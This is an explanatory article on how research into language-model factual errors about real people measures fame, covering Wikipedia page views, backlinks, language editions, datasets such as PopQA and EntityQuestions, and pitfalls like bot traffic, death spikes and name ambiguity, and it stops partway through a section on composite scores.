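# How studies of language-model errors about people measure fame

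## What studies of errors about people mean by fame

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things about real people, such as a wrong birthplace, a degree the person never took or a prize that went to somebody else. Researchers often report that these errors are more common for obscure people than for famous ones. They can't observe fame directly, so for each study they choose a fame measure, a number that stands for how well known a person is, which many papers call a "popularity proxy". Common choices are page views (how many times readers opened the person's Wikipedia article in a stated period), backlinks (links to that article from other Wikipedia articles), the mention count (how often a body of text refers to the person) and search volume (how often people look the person up in a search engine).

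These numbers can differ widely for the same person. An invented example is Mary Clark, a retired appeals judge. Readers open her Wikipedia article about 60 times a month. About 900 other articles link to it, because she decided cases that have their own articles and because her colleagues' articles list every judge of the court. A web search for "Mary Clark" returns hundreds of thousands of pages, nearly all about other women with that name. She is obscure by page views, more famous than most novelists by backlinks, and a celebrity by a raw count of her name. If a model gets her birthplace wrong, the mistake would count as an error about an obscure person in a study based on page views, but as an error about a famous person in one based on backlinks.

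### Three meanings of fame

Some of this disagreement is noise, such as the shared name. The rest arises because the numbers measure different things.

In ordinary speech, fame means public attention. Ramirez and Hagen (2018), in *The quantitative measure and statistical distribution of fame*, define it as a person's degree of renown in a given population at a particular time. They note that researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Under this definition, Judge Clark's fame depends on the population and the time. Lawyers in her state may all know her while the general public does not, and she was better known in the year of her biggest case than she is now. The definition also leaves out achievement, so a distinguished career does not by itself make her famous.

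"Fame" can also mean exposure, the amount of text about a person in a model's training data. That data ends at some date, the training cut-off, so exposure stays fixed while attention changes. A singer who became famous last month has plenty of attention but hardly any exposure. For this reason, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted page views only up to the end of 2024, when the training text of the models they examined ends. A Victorian preacher whose sermons fill digital libraries, however, may have far more exposure than present interest in him would suggest. An equally renowned contemporary may have very little if nobody digitised the newspapers that covered him. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, call such undigitised history the "Forgotten Past".

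Fame can also mean the availability of a particular fact in the training text. Suppose that 3,000 training documents mention Judge Clark, that 2,500 of them name her court and that two give her birthplace. Her attention and exposure are the same whichever fact a question asks about, but the training text supports the answer about her court far better. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measures availability for entities of every kind. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, it counts the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, a figure called a co-occurrence count. The dataset in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) includes one count for mentions of the entity and another for mentions of the relationship that the question asks about.

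A co-occurrence count is still only a stand-in for how often documents state a fact. A document can name Judge Clark and the city of Buffalo because she once heard a case there. Another can give her birthplace without naming it, through a phrase like "his hometown" or "the city". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) lists both phrases among the ways that real text refers to Buffalo. The word "Buffalo" alone may also mean the football team.

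Some papers define popularity by a fact's answer rather than by the person the fact is about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, call a fact popular when many other facts in their database have the same answer. By that definition, the fact that someone was born in Paris is popular knowledge, whether or not the person is famous.

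### Which of them can cause an error

Reading a Wikipedia article doesn't change its text, so attention to a person cannot by itself make a model right or wrong about them. Attention affects the model indirectly, because people write about those who interest them, that writing enters the training text, and some of it states the fact in question. A person's exposure in the training text affects the model's answer more directly than attention does, and whether the text states the fact affects it most directly.

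Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to measure how often a fact appears rather than how many documents discuss the person. Birthdays follow no pattern, so Judge Clark's can't be worked out from anything else about her, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For facts like this, they show that a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate text, should err at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by scoring a blank answer zero, the same as a wrong one.

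Exposure may still matter by itself where facts follow a pattern. A model could estimate Judge Clark's birth year from enough text about her career, even if no document states it. Because her name is common, text about other Mary Clarks can also lead to a wrong answer, so a high count of the name could be associated with more errors.

Other factors are correlated with fame and could cause errors on their own. Questions about obscure people may be harder, and the reference answers to them may be wrong more often because fewer people have checked them. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) raises a similar concern about multiple-choice tests, where an option's popularity is hard to separate from the difficulty of the question and the plausibility of the answers.

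Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the training text, but not by measuring a correlation. Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents that named both the subject and the answer of certain questions, then retrained a model without them. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 invented people, each of whom gets exactly 40 training sentences. Only the balance of sentences tying the person to one institution or another changes. Deleting documents doesn't change how famous Dante is, and the invented people have no public at all, so any change in the answers must come from the text.

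### What researchers use a fame measure for

The simplest use of a fame measure is in sampling. Most people with a Wikipedia article are obscure, so a study that draws names at random ends up with almost nobody famous. Researchers avoid this by dividing the measure into ranges, called bins in this field and fame groups here, and choosing some people from each. The measure has to be easy to obtain and available for every candidate. Page views meet both conditions for people who have an article, but people without one are left out.

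A fame measure can also help predict errors, even if fame doesn't cause them. If the measure predicts that a model will probably be wrong about Judge Clark, a system can look her up instead. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses monthly page views as a stand-in for how often the web discusses a subject, because counting mentions across billions of words takes massive computation and can give noisy results. Page views are also available when a company keeps its training text secret, which makes counting impossible.

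If errors become rarer as page views rise, page views don't show whether the cause is the model's greater exposure to the person, wider availability of the fact, or easier questions. Counting how often the person and the fact appear together in the model's training text is a much better way to explain errors, but researchers can only do this for the few models whose training text is public.

That same count is less suitable for comparing models, because Judge Clark might be well covered in one model's training text and nearly absent from another's. If each model had its own fame groups, "obscure people" would mean different people for each, and a difference in error rate could reflect the people rather than the models. An outside number such as page views keeps the groups the same. But if one model's text ends in 2023 and another's in 2025, current page views could place someone who became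 known in 2024 among the famous, which would be unfair to the older model. Using page views from before the earlier cut-off avoids this.

### Heavy tails and logarithmic scales

A quantity with many small values and a few enormous ones has a heavy-tailed distribution. City population is an example, since the largest city in the United States has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest. Height varies much less. Most adults are roughly similar in height, and Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, puts the tallest man on record at 4.8 times the height of the shortest.

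Attention is heavy-tailed too. In *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2021) counted views of English Wikipedia articles on all subjects, not just people, over a month in spring 2019. Half of the articles had fewer than 42 views, while the average was 700. The 1,550 most visited articles, out of about 5.8 million, received a tenth of all views. A random sample of 500 articles would have about a one-in-eight chance of including any of those 1,550. Researchers call the great majority of people, who each have little attention or text, the long tail. Badhe and colleagues point out that the literature has no single definition of long-tail knowledge, so researchers choose where the tail begins in each study.

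On an ordinary scale, nearly everyone would be bunched near zero. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the number by the same factor, usually ten (10, 100, 1,000, 10,000). Judge Clark's 60 monthly views and a television contestant's 40,000 are 2.8 tenfold steps apart. A logarithmic scale also makes sense because a hundred extra documents could matter a great deal for someone who has ten but hardly at all for someone who has a million. The scale can't include zero, so a study has to add one to every count or treat people with no backlinks separately.

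### Rank correlation

Rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how far two measures put people in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's rho. Here are five invented people, with their rank on each measure in brackets:

| Person | Monthly page views | Backlinks |
|---|---|---|
| Television contestant | 40,000 (1) | 12 (4) |
| Novelist | 6,000 (2) | 300 (2) |
| Footballer | 400 (3) | 80 (3) |
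| Judge Clark | 60 (4) | 900 (1) |
| Village mayor | 15 (5) | 4 (5) |

When there are no ties, rho = 1 - 6S / (n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of people and S is the sum of the squared differences between each person's two ranks. The contestant's two ranks differ by three places, as do the judge's, so S is 3² + 3² = 18 and rho is 1 - 108/120, or 0.1. The two rankings are barely correlated, although the other three people have the same rank in both. Without the contestant and the judge, rho would be 1. Rho depends only on order, so switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change it.

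### Fame slope and error rate

The fame slope is the change in error rate for each tenfold rise in the fame measure. Suppose a model is wrong 60% of the time about people with 100 monthly page views, 45% of the time about people with 1,000, and 30% of the time about people with 10,000. The slope is then -15 percentage points.

Slopes from different measures are hard to compare. Suppose the mention counts for these same people range from 10 to 100,000. That is four tenfold steps, compared with two for page views. The same fall of 30 points now gives a slope of -7.5, so the link between fame and error looks half as strong even though the model and its errors are the same.

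The error rate, the share of a model's answers or claims that are false, needs equal care, because a model can decline to answer. Imagine a cautious model that gets 100 questions about obscure people and 100 about famous ones:

| | Obscure people | Famous people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong | 20 | 25 |
| Refused | 70 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 25% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 67% | 26% |
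| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 22% | 83% |

The model's error rate is slightly higher for famous people when refusals are included in the denominator, but far higher for obscure people when they are excluded. As Şenol (2026) explains in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, the error rate over all questions equals the share of questions answered times the error rate among those answers. For the obscure people here, that is 30% times 67%, or 20%.

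The last row follows *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. The paper calls this the "hallucination rate", but Şenol uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions.

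The share of refusals also depends on what the researchers tell the model. Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if confident. In its run of *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark of short factual questions, Epoch AI tells models that the exercise is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The same model could refuse most questions about Judge Clark under the first instruction and guess at all of them under the second, even though neither its training nor her fame had changed.

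## Wikipedia page views

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, publishes the page views of each article for free. A person's page-view count depends on which visitors, languages, months and article titles the researcher includes.

### How researchers obtain the number

To request data from the public pageviews service, a researcher specifies a language edition, an article title and a range of dates. *Accessing Wikimedia Pageviews Data* explains that the researcher can also choose the platform (desktop or mobile) and the type of visitor. The data begin in July 2015, so they don't cover the attention a person received before then. Each page load counts as a view, so a reader who opens Judge Clark's article five times adds five views. For privacy reasons, Wikimedia doesn't release the location of an individual article's readers, so a researcher can't separate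 the views from one country.

The service divides visitors into people ("user"), search-engine crawlers ("spider") and other programs ("automated"). Wikimedia added the automated class in April 2020, and it notes beside its traffic figures that the "user" count in the early data includes automated visits. A total that runs from 2015 to the present therefore combines years that were filtered differently.

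Bot traffic distorts page views most for obscure people. According to slides from Wikimedia, bots account for 35% of page views, and crawlers visit unpopular pages too. A single program that opened every article once a day would add 30 views a month to each. That would raise Judge Clark's monthly count by half, from 60 to 90, but barely change the television contestant's 40,000.

Some bots get past the filter. NDTV's *Wikipedia claims human page views down because bots are stealing data* quotes a Wikimedia post about unusually high traffic around May 2025, mostly from Brazil, that looked human. Much of it came from bots built to evade detection, and Wikimedia reclassified its data for March to August. May figures downloaded in June could therefore differ from those downloaded in November. In *Wikipedia at 25*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) added their own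 filter, dropping any page with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, since such lopsided traffic often comes from bots.

Studies count page views over different periods. Zhang and colleagues, who report their settings in full, use total views from human visitors in 2024. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about entities of all kinds, combines views from 2017 to 2025 with five other quantities into one popularity score. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, use total views from October 2025 to October 2026.

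Whether a study reports total views or the monthly average makes little difference if the period is the same for everybody. Dividing by the number of months leaves people in the same order, and it leaves the fame slope unchanged because everyone moves the same distance along the logarithmic scale. The unit does matter once a study sets a cut-off such as "fewer than 100 views", and papers disagree about the unit used in one dataset. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes the popularity figures in its dataset as monthly page views, while *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as cumulative. *KARLA* (2026) uses a subset of 1,399 obscure entities from that dataset and says that each has fewer than 100 views a week. The footballer with 400 views a month would fall below a weekly cut-off of 100 but well above a monthly one.

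### PopQA

The practice of sorting questions by page views comes largely from *When Not to Trust Language Models*. The paper hypothesised that models memorise facts about a subject better when the web discusses that subject often. Existing question sets were mostly about popular subjects, so the paper introduced PopQA, a new set of about 14,000 questions.

They started from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object, such as a person, "place of birth" and a city. They wrote a template by hand for each of 16 relationships, such as "In what city was [subject] born?". The six templates for occupation, place of birth, father, mother, religion and sport can be about people. Others ask who directed a film, who wrote a book or what a country's capital is, so the overall results describe entities of all kinds, not just people.

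The researchers preferred page views to counts of training text because of cost and secrecy, and also because they wanted a measure that a system could look up before the model answers. They therefore used the page views of the subject named in the question rather than those of the answer.

To include enough popular entities in PopQA, the researchers favoured those whose names appeared often in an 800-megabyte sample of web text, rather than selecting by page views. They kept a fact only if f > exp(8R - 6), where f is the frequency of the subject's names in the sample and R is a random number between 0 and 1. If f is a plain count, a subject with eight or more appearances always passes, one with a single appearance passes three times in four, and one with none never does. PopQA would then leave out the people least written about, even though its results are often cited as evidence about the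 long tail. A woman called Mary Clark would pass easily because mentions of other people with that name would also count.

The researchers tested ten models without letting them look anything up, and marked an answer correct if it contained any accepted answer. The strongest models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which reached 35% accuracy overall. The researchers then correlated correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with the logarithm of the subject's page views. The correlation was about 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003 and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a much smaller open model. Even for davinci-003, a straight line through log page views would account for only about 16% of the variation in correctness (0.4 squared).

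On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, davinci-003 answered 19% correctly and the smaller GPT-Neo 20B answered 16% correctly. The scoring doesn't count refusals as correct, so the other 81% isn't strictly an error rate for davinci-003. Larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 views. The researchers concluded that no practical increase in model size would extend reliable knowledge far into the long tail of less-viewed subjects.

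The correlation also varied with the relationship being tested. It was often high for occupations, where the models did poorly, and low for sports, where they were more accurate. A model can sometimes guess a nationality from a name, or give the most common answer when there are few possibilities, without needing any text about the person. In EntityQuestions, a second dataset the researchers tested, accuracy on capital-city questions followed a U-shape as page views increased. A study with mainly guessable questions will therefore find a weaker link between fame and error than one about occupations, even if both use page views and the same people.

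The researchers used the correlation to build a system that looks up a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold, which they set separately for each relationship. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, higher than any system that always or never looked up passages.

### Later models

These results are dated, since the models are from 2022 or earlier. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested newer but small models on PopQA in *Beyond Math and Code*. Without extra training, Llama 3.2 3B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly, Qwen3 4B 17.7%, Qwen3 8B 21.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 32.0%. All four scored below GPT-3's 35%, though the prompts and scoring differ. Extra training that rewarded well-supported sentences raised the scores to between 22% and 37%. Looking facts up helps more. A small model in *Co-LMLM* (2026) that retrieves facts as it writes correctly answered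 50.6% of the questions about PopQA's 1,399 obscure entities.

For much stronger models, the best evidence using page views comes from a different dataset. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles on all subjects. They separated errors where the model has not stored the fact from errors where it has stored the fact but can't produce it when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer and checked whether it could supply the answer. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact, two of them in reverse (such as which band first played at a certain club, instead of where the band first played).

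Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed articles and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. When the model worked through intermediate steps before answering, this recall gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. The 2022 forecast about the long tail therefore no longer holds for storage, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Page views still predict which questions the model gets wrong, but low page views no longer mean that the model lacks the fact.

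### Deaths and sudden fame

A person's death can raise their page views within hours, so that the views no longer reflect how much text about them was in a model's training data. Before 10 September 2025, the article on the American activist Charlie Kirk had 5.2 million views in total. According to Seets and colleagues, it received nearly 15 million on that day, when he was killed at a public event, and 39 million over the month. This raised his average since July 2015 from about 43,000 views a month to about 360,000, an almost tenfold increase. For a model whose training data ended in 2024, an average that includes September 2025 therefore greatly overstates his coverage in that data.

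Spikes of that size are rare even among the famous. The Pudding (2018), an online magazine of data journalism, found that only 84 of the more than 1,300 notable people who had died in the preceding three years passed half a million Wikipedia page views in the 48 hours after reports of their deaths. Prince's article gathered more than 11 million. In a large sample, deaths will badly distort the fame rankings of a few people and leave most unchanged. They matter more in a study that picks the most-viewed people, because a spike can put someone on the list.

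A window that ends at the training cut-off removes the spike if the person died after the cut-off. If the person died earlier, the spike stays in, and the median month is the better remedy because one extraordinary month hardly moves it. The median may overcorrect slightly, since a model can learn from the obituaries and news reports that follow a death. The newsletter Stat Significant reports that views also stay above their old level for years after a celebrity's death, although this effect is small compared with the first spike.

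People who become famous after the cut-off pose a different problem, because their page views stay high. Robert Prevost was a little-known cardinal until he became Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, when his article had 13.8 million views. Wolfram's *Most Viewed People on Wikipedia in 2025* (2026) uses him to illustrate how an event can shift a person's baseline, the level to which views settle afterwards. Recent page views greatly overstate how much a model trained on text from before his election could have learned about him. Only a window that ends at the cut-off avoids this, since he was pope for most of 2025 and even that year's median month would be too high.

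Three invented people show why a study may need both remedies. The model's training text ends in April. A novelist has 6,000 page views a month. A poet has 600 a month, except in March, when she dies and has 600,000. A singer has 50 a month through April and 200,000 a month from May, after a hit song.

| Monthly page views | Novelist | Poet | Singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, January to December | 6,000 | 50,550 | 133,350 |
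| Median, January to December | 6,000 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Average, January to April | 6,000 | 150,450 | 50 |
| Median, January to April | 6,000 | 600 | 50 |

Ending the window at the cut-off distorts the poet's average more, because the spike is then one month in four instead of one in twelve. Only the median monthly page views before the cut-off rank all three sensibly.

The Pudding's *What Does the Path to Fame Look Like?* (2018) uses a stricter measure than the median, called "sustained pageviews". It sets eight levels, from 50 to 10,000 views, and compares them with a person's monthly averages. A person reaches a level only if their averages never fall below it again. The poet would be at the 500 level despite her 600,000 views in March. This rule fails if the spike comes in the last month of the data, because any later drop is not recorded.

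### Cases that a different window doesn't repair

Page views understate the Victorian preacher's exposure in every month because the years when people read about him came long before the data begin in July 2015. Using a window that ends at the cut-off or taking a median month therefore doesn't help. Counting mentions in the training text, as Mozafari and colleagues do, would include the sermons and the books that discuss them.

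Page views can also overstate the fame of historical figures. The article on J. Robert Oppenheimer had 14.2 million views in July 2023, the month the film about him opened. Using the median month removes the effect of a short spike like this. Cleopatra's views are harder to correct because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query, and people opened her article without being particularly interested in her. If such an error lasts for most of the window, it raises the median too. Seets and colleagues left her out.

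English page views can also understate a model's exposure to people known mainly in other languages. English Wikipedia has received 49% of all Wikipedia page views since 2015, compared with 7% for the Japanese edition and 3% for the Chinese one. A television presenter known only in Japan may have few readers on English Wikipedia, even though a model's training data includes a lot of Japanese text about her. Her English page views are too low every month, so changing the time window or taking the median doesn't correct the problem. Adding up page views from all language editions helps, and Wikimedia provides a tool for this. It helps less for someone famous in mainland China, where the government has blocked Wikipedia since April 2019 and many readers use a similar site, Baidu Baike, instead.

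However, a person's main language does not always predict who reads about them. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but the Hindi Wikipedia ranks only 25th by page views. Many Indian readers evidently use the English edition, since its most-viewed article in June 2020 was about Sushant Singh Rajput, a Hindi film actor who died that month.

Some mistakes come from requesting the wrong article title. The article about the musician Prince is titled "Prince (musician)", so a program that requests "Prince" gets the views of an article about the royal title. Such errors can make the count too high or too low. A program that looks for Judge Clark under "Mary Clark" might find a much more famous Mary Clark, or a page that only lists people with that name.

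Article titles also change. If a reader follows an old title that now redirects to the article, Wikimedia counts the view under the old title. The title "Meghan Markle" had 11.8 million views in May 2018, the month she married Prince Harry. The article is now called "Meghan, Duchess of Sussex", and a request for that title alone leaves out those views. Changing the time window doesn't correct either mistake. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by finding the article through the person's Wikidata number, which doesn't depend on the name, and by including views from redirects.

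PopQA identifies its subjects by Wikidata number, so its page views belong to the right entity, but its questions contain only the name. One asks for the occupation of Michael Shelley, meaning a singer-songwriter who shares his name with a mathematician. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a Wikipedia passage to help it, the passage was about the mathematician, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong. *Co-LMLM* gives the example of a question about the author of *Rage*, a title that at least five books share. An answer that is true of someone or something else with the same name still counts as an error about an obscure subject.

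### Sustained and brief attention in the 2026 audit

Wang and Song compare how models treat people with lasting attention and people with a single spike. They took the 1,000 articles about people with the most English page views between October 2025 and October 2026. Five turned out not to be about individuals (one was about a dynasty), which left 995 people. They divided these people into thirds by total page views, and also grouped them by whether attention was sustained, intermittent or confined to a single month.

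They then wrote short texts about ordinary people who happen to have famous names. In one kind of text, someone called Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. The model has to give the person's occupation, age group and country using only what the text supports. The text supports none of them, so the right response is "cannot determine". Each text also had a version with an invented name, for comparison.

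Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered these three questions correctly, so their results did not differ between attention groups. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled in facts about the celebrity and labelled the gardener an entertainer. It gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for invented names. The difference was 30.7 points for people with sustained attention, 18.0 for those with intermittent attention and 7.3 for those with a single spike. The gap between sustained and single-spike attention was 23.4 points (95% confidence interval 15.7 to 31.7). Total page views made much less difference. The thirds by total views differed by 6.0 points, which Wang and Song could not distinguish from zero.

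One possible reason is that lasting attention produces more text than a single busy month. The page views also run up to the month of the test, so some of the spikes may have come too late for the model's training data. But GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 98.5% of the names, and did so slightly more often in the least-viewed third than in the most-viewed third. Profession may explain part of the pattern, since the effect was 26.5 points for musicians and 13.9 for film and television personalities. All 995 people are among the most-viewed in the world, which makes the weak result for total views less surprising, and a comparison that included Judge Clark could come out differently.

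The audit also counts unsupported labels rather than false ones. Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without support from the text, 354 were true of the celebrity, and most studies of errors about people would count them as correct answers. The results suggest that steady attention predicts better than a high total whether a model will draw on what it knows about a famous person, but they don't show whether it makes fewer factual errors about that person.

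## Backlinks and other counts from Wikipedia and Wikidata

Wikipedia editors create backlinks when they link to a person's article from other articles. If an editor writing about a court case links the judge's name, the judge's article gains a backlink, whether or not anybody clicks on it. Unlike page views, which measure readers' interest, the backlink count therefore reflects editors' judgement that a person matters to other subjects. A person whom few readers now look up, such as a Victorian preacher, can still have backlinks from articles on churches and hymns.

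Researchers count links in slightly different ways. *Wikiometrics* (2016), a method for ranking entities with Wikipedia data, counts distinct linking articles, so three links from one article count as one. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, count how often Wikipedia pages link to an entity. The two counts are usually close because, under Wikipedia's style guide, editors should link a name where it first appears and not at every later mention. Backlinks therefore show roughly how many articles refer to a person, but not how much those articles say about them. An article that discusses Judge Clark for forty sentences and one that names her once in a list each give her one backlink.

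### Offices, teams and awards

Many links come from navigation boxes rather than sentences. A navigation box is a panel, usually at the foot of an article, that links to a set of related articles. Editors write it once and place it in every article in the set. If a box lists 40 judges, each judge's article gains 39 backlinks, for a total of 1,560, even if none of the articles mentions another judge in its text. List articles, such as a list of a prize's winners, add more.

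Suppose that 520 of Judge Clark's 900 backlinks come from panels in case articles that name every judge who sat, 340 come from navigation boxes, and only 40 come from sentences in which an editor wrote something about her. If most of the novelist's 300 links come from sentences, the novelist would easily outrank her once a researcher removed the other links. Wikipedia's "What links here" tool lists links from sentences together with those from panels and navigation boxes, so a researcher has to search the text of the linking articles to separate them.

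Bulk links mostly go to people who held a position that Wikipedia lists. Politicians, judges, bishops and monarchs get them from their offices, often through boxes that link each holder to their predecessor and successor. Footballers get them from squads and season articles. Naturalists can get them from the species they named, which is why so many articles about plants and animals link to Carl Linnaeus. Novelists, television contestants and people in business usually get fewer.

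The effect also differs by period. Modern athletes gain links because editors write separate articles for each season and tournament. Medieval kings and popes gain links from long lists of people who held their offices, but merchants have no such lists. A group of heavily linked people will therefore contain many athletes and officeholders, and its error rate will partly reflect the questions researchers can ask about them.

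PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages, reduces the effect of bulk links by giving them different weights. An article's score is

PR(p) = (1 - d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every article q that links to p,

where N is the number of articles, L(q) is the number of links in article q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link from an article with 200 links passes on only a two-hundredth of that article's score. This weakens large navigation boxes, although the judges in a box still pass part of their scores to one another. *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* (2022), which tests ways of working out whom a name in a news article refers to, uses PageRank on Wikipedia's links and, separately, on Wikidata's.

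### EntityQuestions

*When Not to Trust Language Models* describes EntityQuestions, which is older than PopQA, as a sample drawn according to Wikipedia hyperlink counts. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, who built the set, describe a different procedure in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). They chose 24 relationships and, without using link counts, drew up to 1,000 facts at random for each from a dataset that matches Wikidata facts to Wikipedia sentences.

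The procedure still shaped the mix of entities. Each relationship contributes about the same number of questions, however common it is in Wikidata. Eight of the 24 relationships are about people (birthplace, place of death, spouse, child, education, occupation, notable work and playing position), so people account for about a third of the set. The questions about genre and record label add some musicians. Everyone included has at least one fact that matches a Wikipedia sentence, which leaves out people whose facts appear only in Wikidata. Sciavolino and colleagues also dropped relationships with few possible answers, such as gender.

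They used hyperlink counts in a separate analysis of three relationships, one of which was birthplace. They sorted the facts by how many links the subject had, divided the list into eight groups with about the same total number of links, rather than the same number of people, and drew up to 1,000 facts from each group. If the people with a recorded birthplace had eight million backlinks between them, the top group might consist of 500 people with 2,000 links each, and the bottom group of 250,000 people with four each. The sample would include everyone in the top group but only one person in 250 from the bottom group. This allows comparisons between groups, but an average over the whole sample would greatly overrepresent heavily linked people.

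The analysis tested search systems, not chatbots. One system, which compares learned representations of meaning, did well on the most linked entities and much worse on rarer ones. BM25, an older method that matches words, was less sensitive to link counts. The first system returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 25.4% of the main set's birthplace questions, compared with 75.3% for BM25. Performance can therefore depend much more on fame in one system than in another, even when the people and the fame measure are the same.

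EntityQuestions comes without popularity figures, as a table in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* shows, so later studies have to add their own. It also doesn't give Wikidata IDs for its subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* added page views by matching names, and kept only the 82% of questions whose subject's name matched a single Wikidata entry. This would have excluded many questions about people with common names, such as Mary Clark.

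### Language editions

A person's number of language editions is the number of Wikipedias that have an article about them. It shows how far their fame has spread across languages, which English page views and backlinks can't. In *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015) found 997,276 people with a Wikipedia article in May 2013. The dataset includes only the 11,341 of them, about 1%, who had articles in more than 25 languages. It includes Charles Darwin and Nefertiti but not Heather Fargo, a former mayor of Sacramento.

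The measure affects which occupations look famous. The dataset has more than 1,000 soccer players but only one American football player, O.J. Simpson, whose notoriety doesn't come only from sport. Tom Brady and Peyton Manning fell short of the cut-off. A model trained mostly on English text has probably read far more about Brady than about many of those soccer players, so a study of errors in English that used this count could put him in too low a fame group. The count also gives every edition equal weight, although an article in a small edition may be three sentences long. It hardly distinguishes between less famous people, because most have articles in only a few languages.

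Wikidata records a person's Wikipedia articles in different languages as "site links", along with pages on related projects such as Wikiquote, so a count of site links can be higher than the number of language editions with an article on that person. *KGHaluBench* uses "site links" to mean links from other entities, which are closer to backlinks.

### Wikidata statements

A statement in Wikidata is a single fact, such as that a person was born in Buffalo. *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* counts properties, which are kinds of fact, on the assumption that Wikidata holds more information about popular entities. A chemist with 30 awards has 30 award statements but only one award property, so the two counts can rank people differently. The paper also tries an even simpler measure, Wikidata's entry numbers, which follow the order in which entries were created. When several people share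 a name, the method picks the one with the lowest number.

The number of Wikidata statements about a person gives some indication of how much a model knows about them. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) extracted facts about people from a language model and found a correlation of 0.61 between the number of facts extracted and the number in Wikidata. However, it counted the facts the model produced and didn't measure an error rate.

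Statement counts create another problem when a study also takes its questions from Wikidata, because people with too few statements can't be included. KGHaluBench asks about three facts at a time and skips any entity with fewer than three suitable ones. This leaves out the people with the lowest statement counts, and models may well make the most errors about them.

Zhang and colleagues measure popularity by counting the facts that have the same answer, which is Wikidata's equivalent of counting backlinks. Their graph holds 432,562 facts about entities of all kinds. Few people would score highly, since a person is the answer only to questions such as who wrote a book or who somebody's father was. They trained four models on false replacements for certain facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, then checked nearby facts that the models had previously got right. Contrary to the usual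 pattern, the models were more likely to start getting a fact wrong if its answer was heavily connected. The same measure can therefore be associated with fewer errors in a newly trained model and more new errors after an update.

### Article length and editors' lists

Article length is the closest of these counts to exposure, because Wikipedia is a common source of training text and a longer article adds more words about the person to that text. It also partly reflects availability, since a long article has room for a birthplace, a school and a list of prizes. But length depends on editors' habits too. Tables of match results can make an athlete's article long without adding much biography, and editors often move parts of a very famous person's article into separate ones.

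Wikipedia's editors also keep lists of the subjects they consider most important. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) uses the people on one of these lists, Level 4 of the "Vital Articles", to build a dataset called Vital Persons, which keeps 1,640 of the original 1,929 people. Editors deliberately judge people's importance across fields, regions and periods, so a death or a hit song doesn't immediately change who is on the list.

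A list records only whether someone is on it, however, and everyone on this one is prominent, so it can't show whether errors become more common as fame falls. Almost everyone on it is also dead. The dataset has death dates for 1,539 of the 1,640 people, so at most 101 of them, or 6%, can be living. The list is useful because it holds fame roughly constant while the difficulty of the fact varies. Ellinger and Groh chose these people to separate familiarity with a person from knowledge of precise details. For example, a model may give the correct birth year every time it answers but a different day.

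### Composite scores

Some researchers combine several counts into one score. Yu and colleagues do this in their Historical Popularity Index:

HPI = ln L + ln L* + log₄ A + ln v - ln CV

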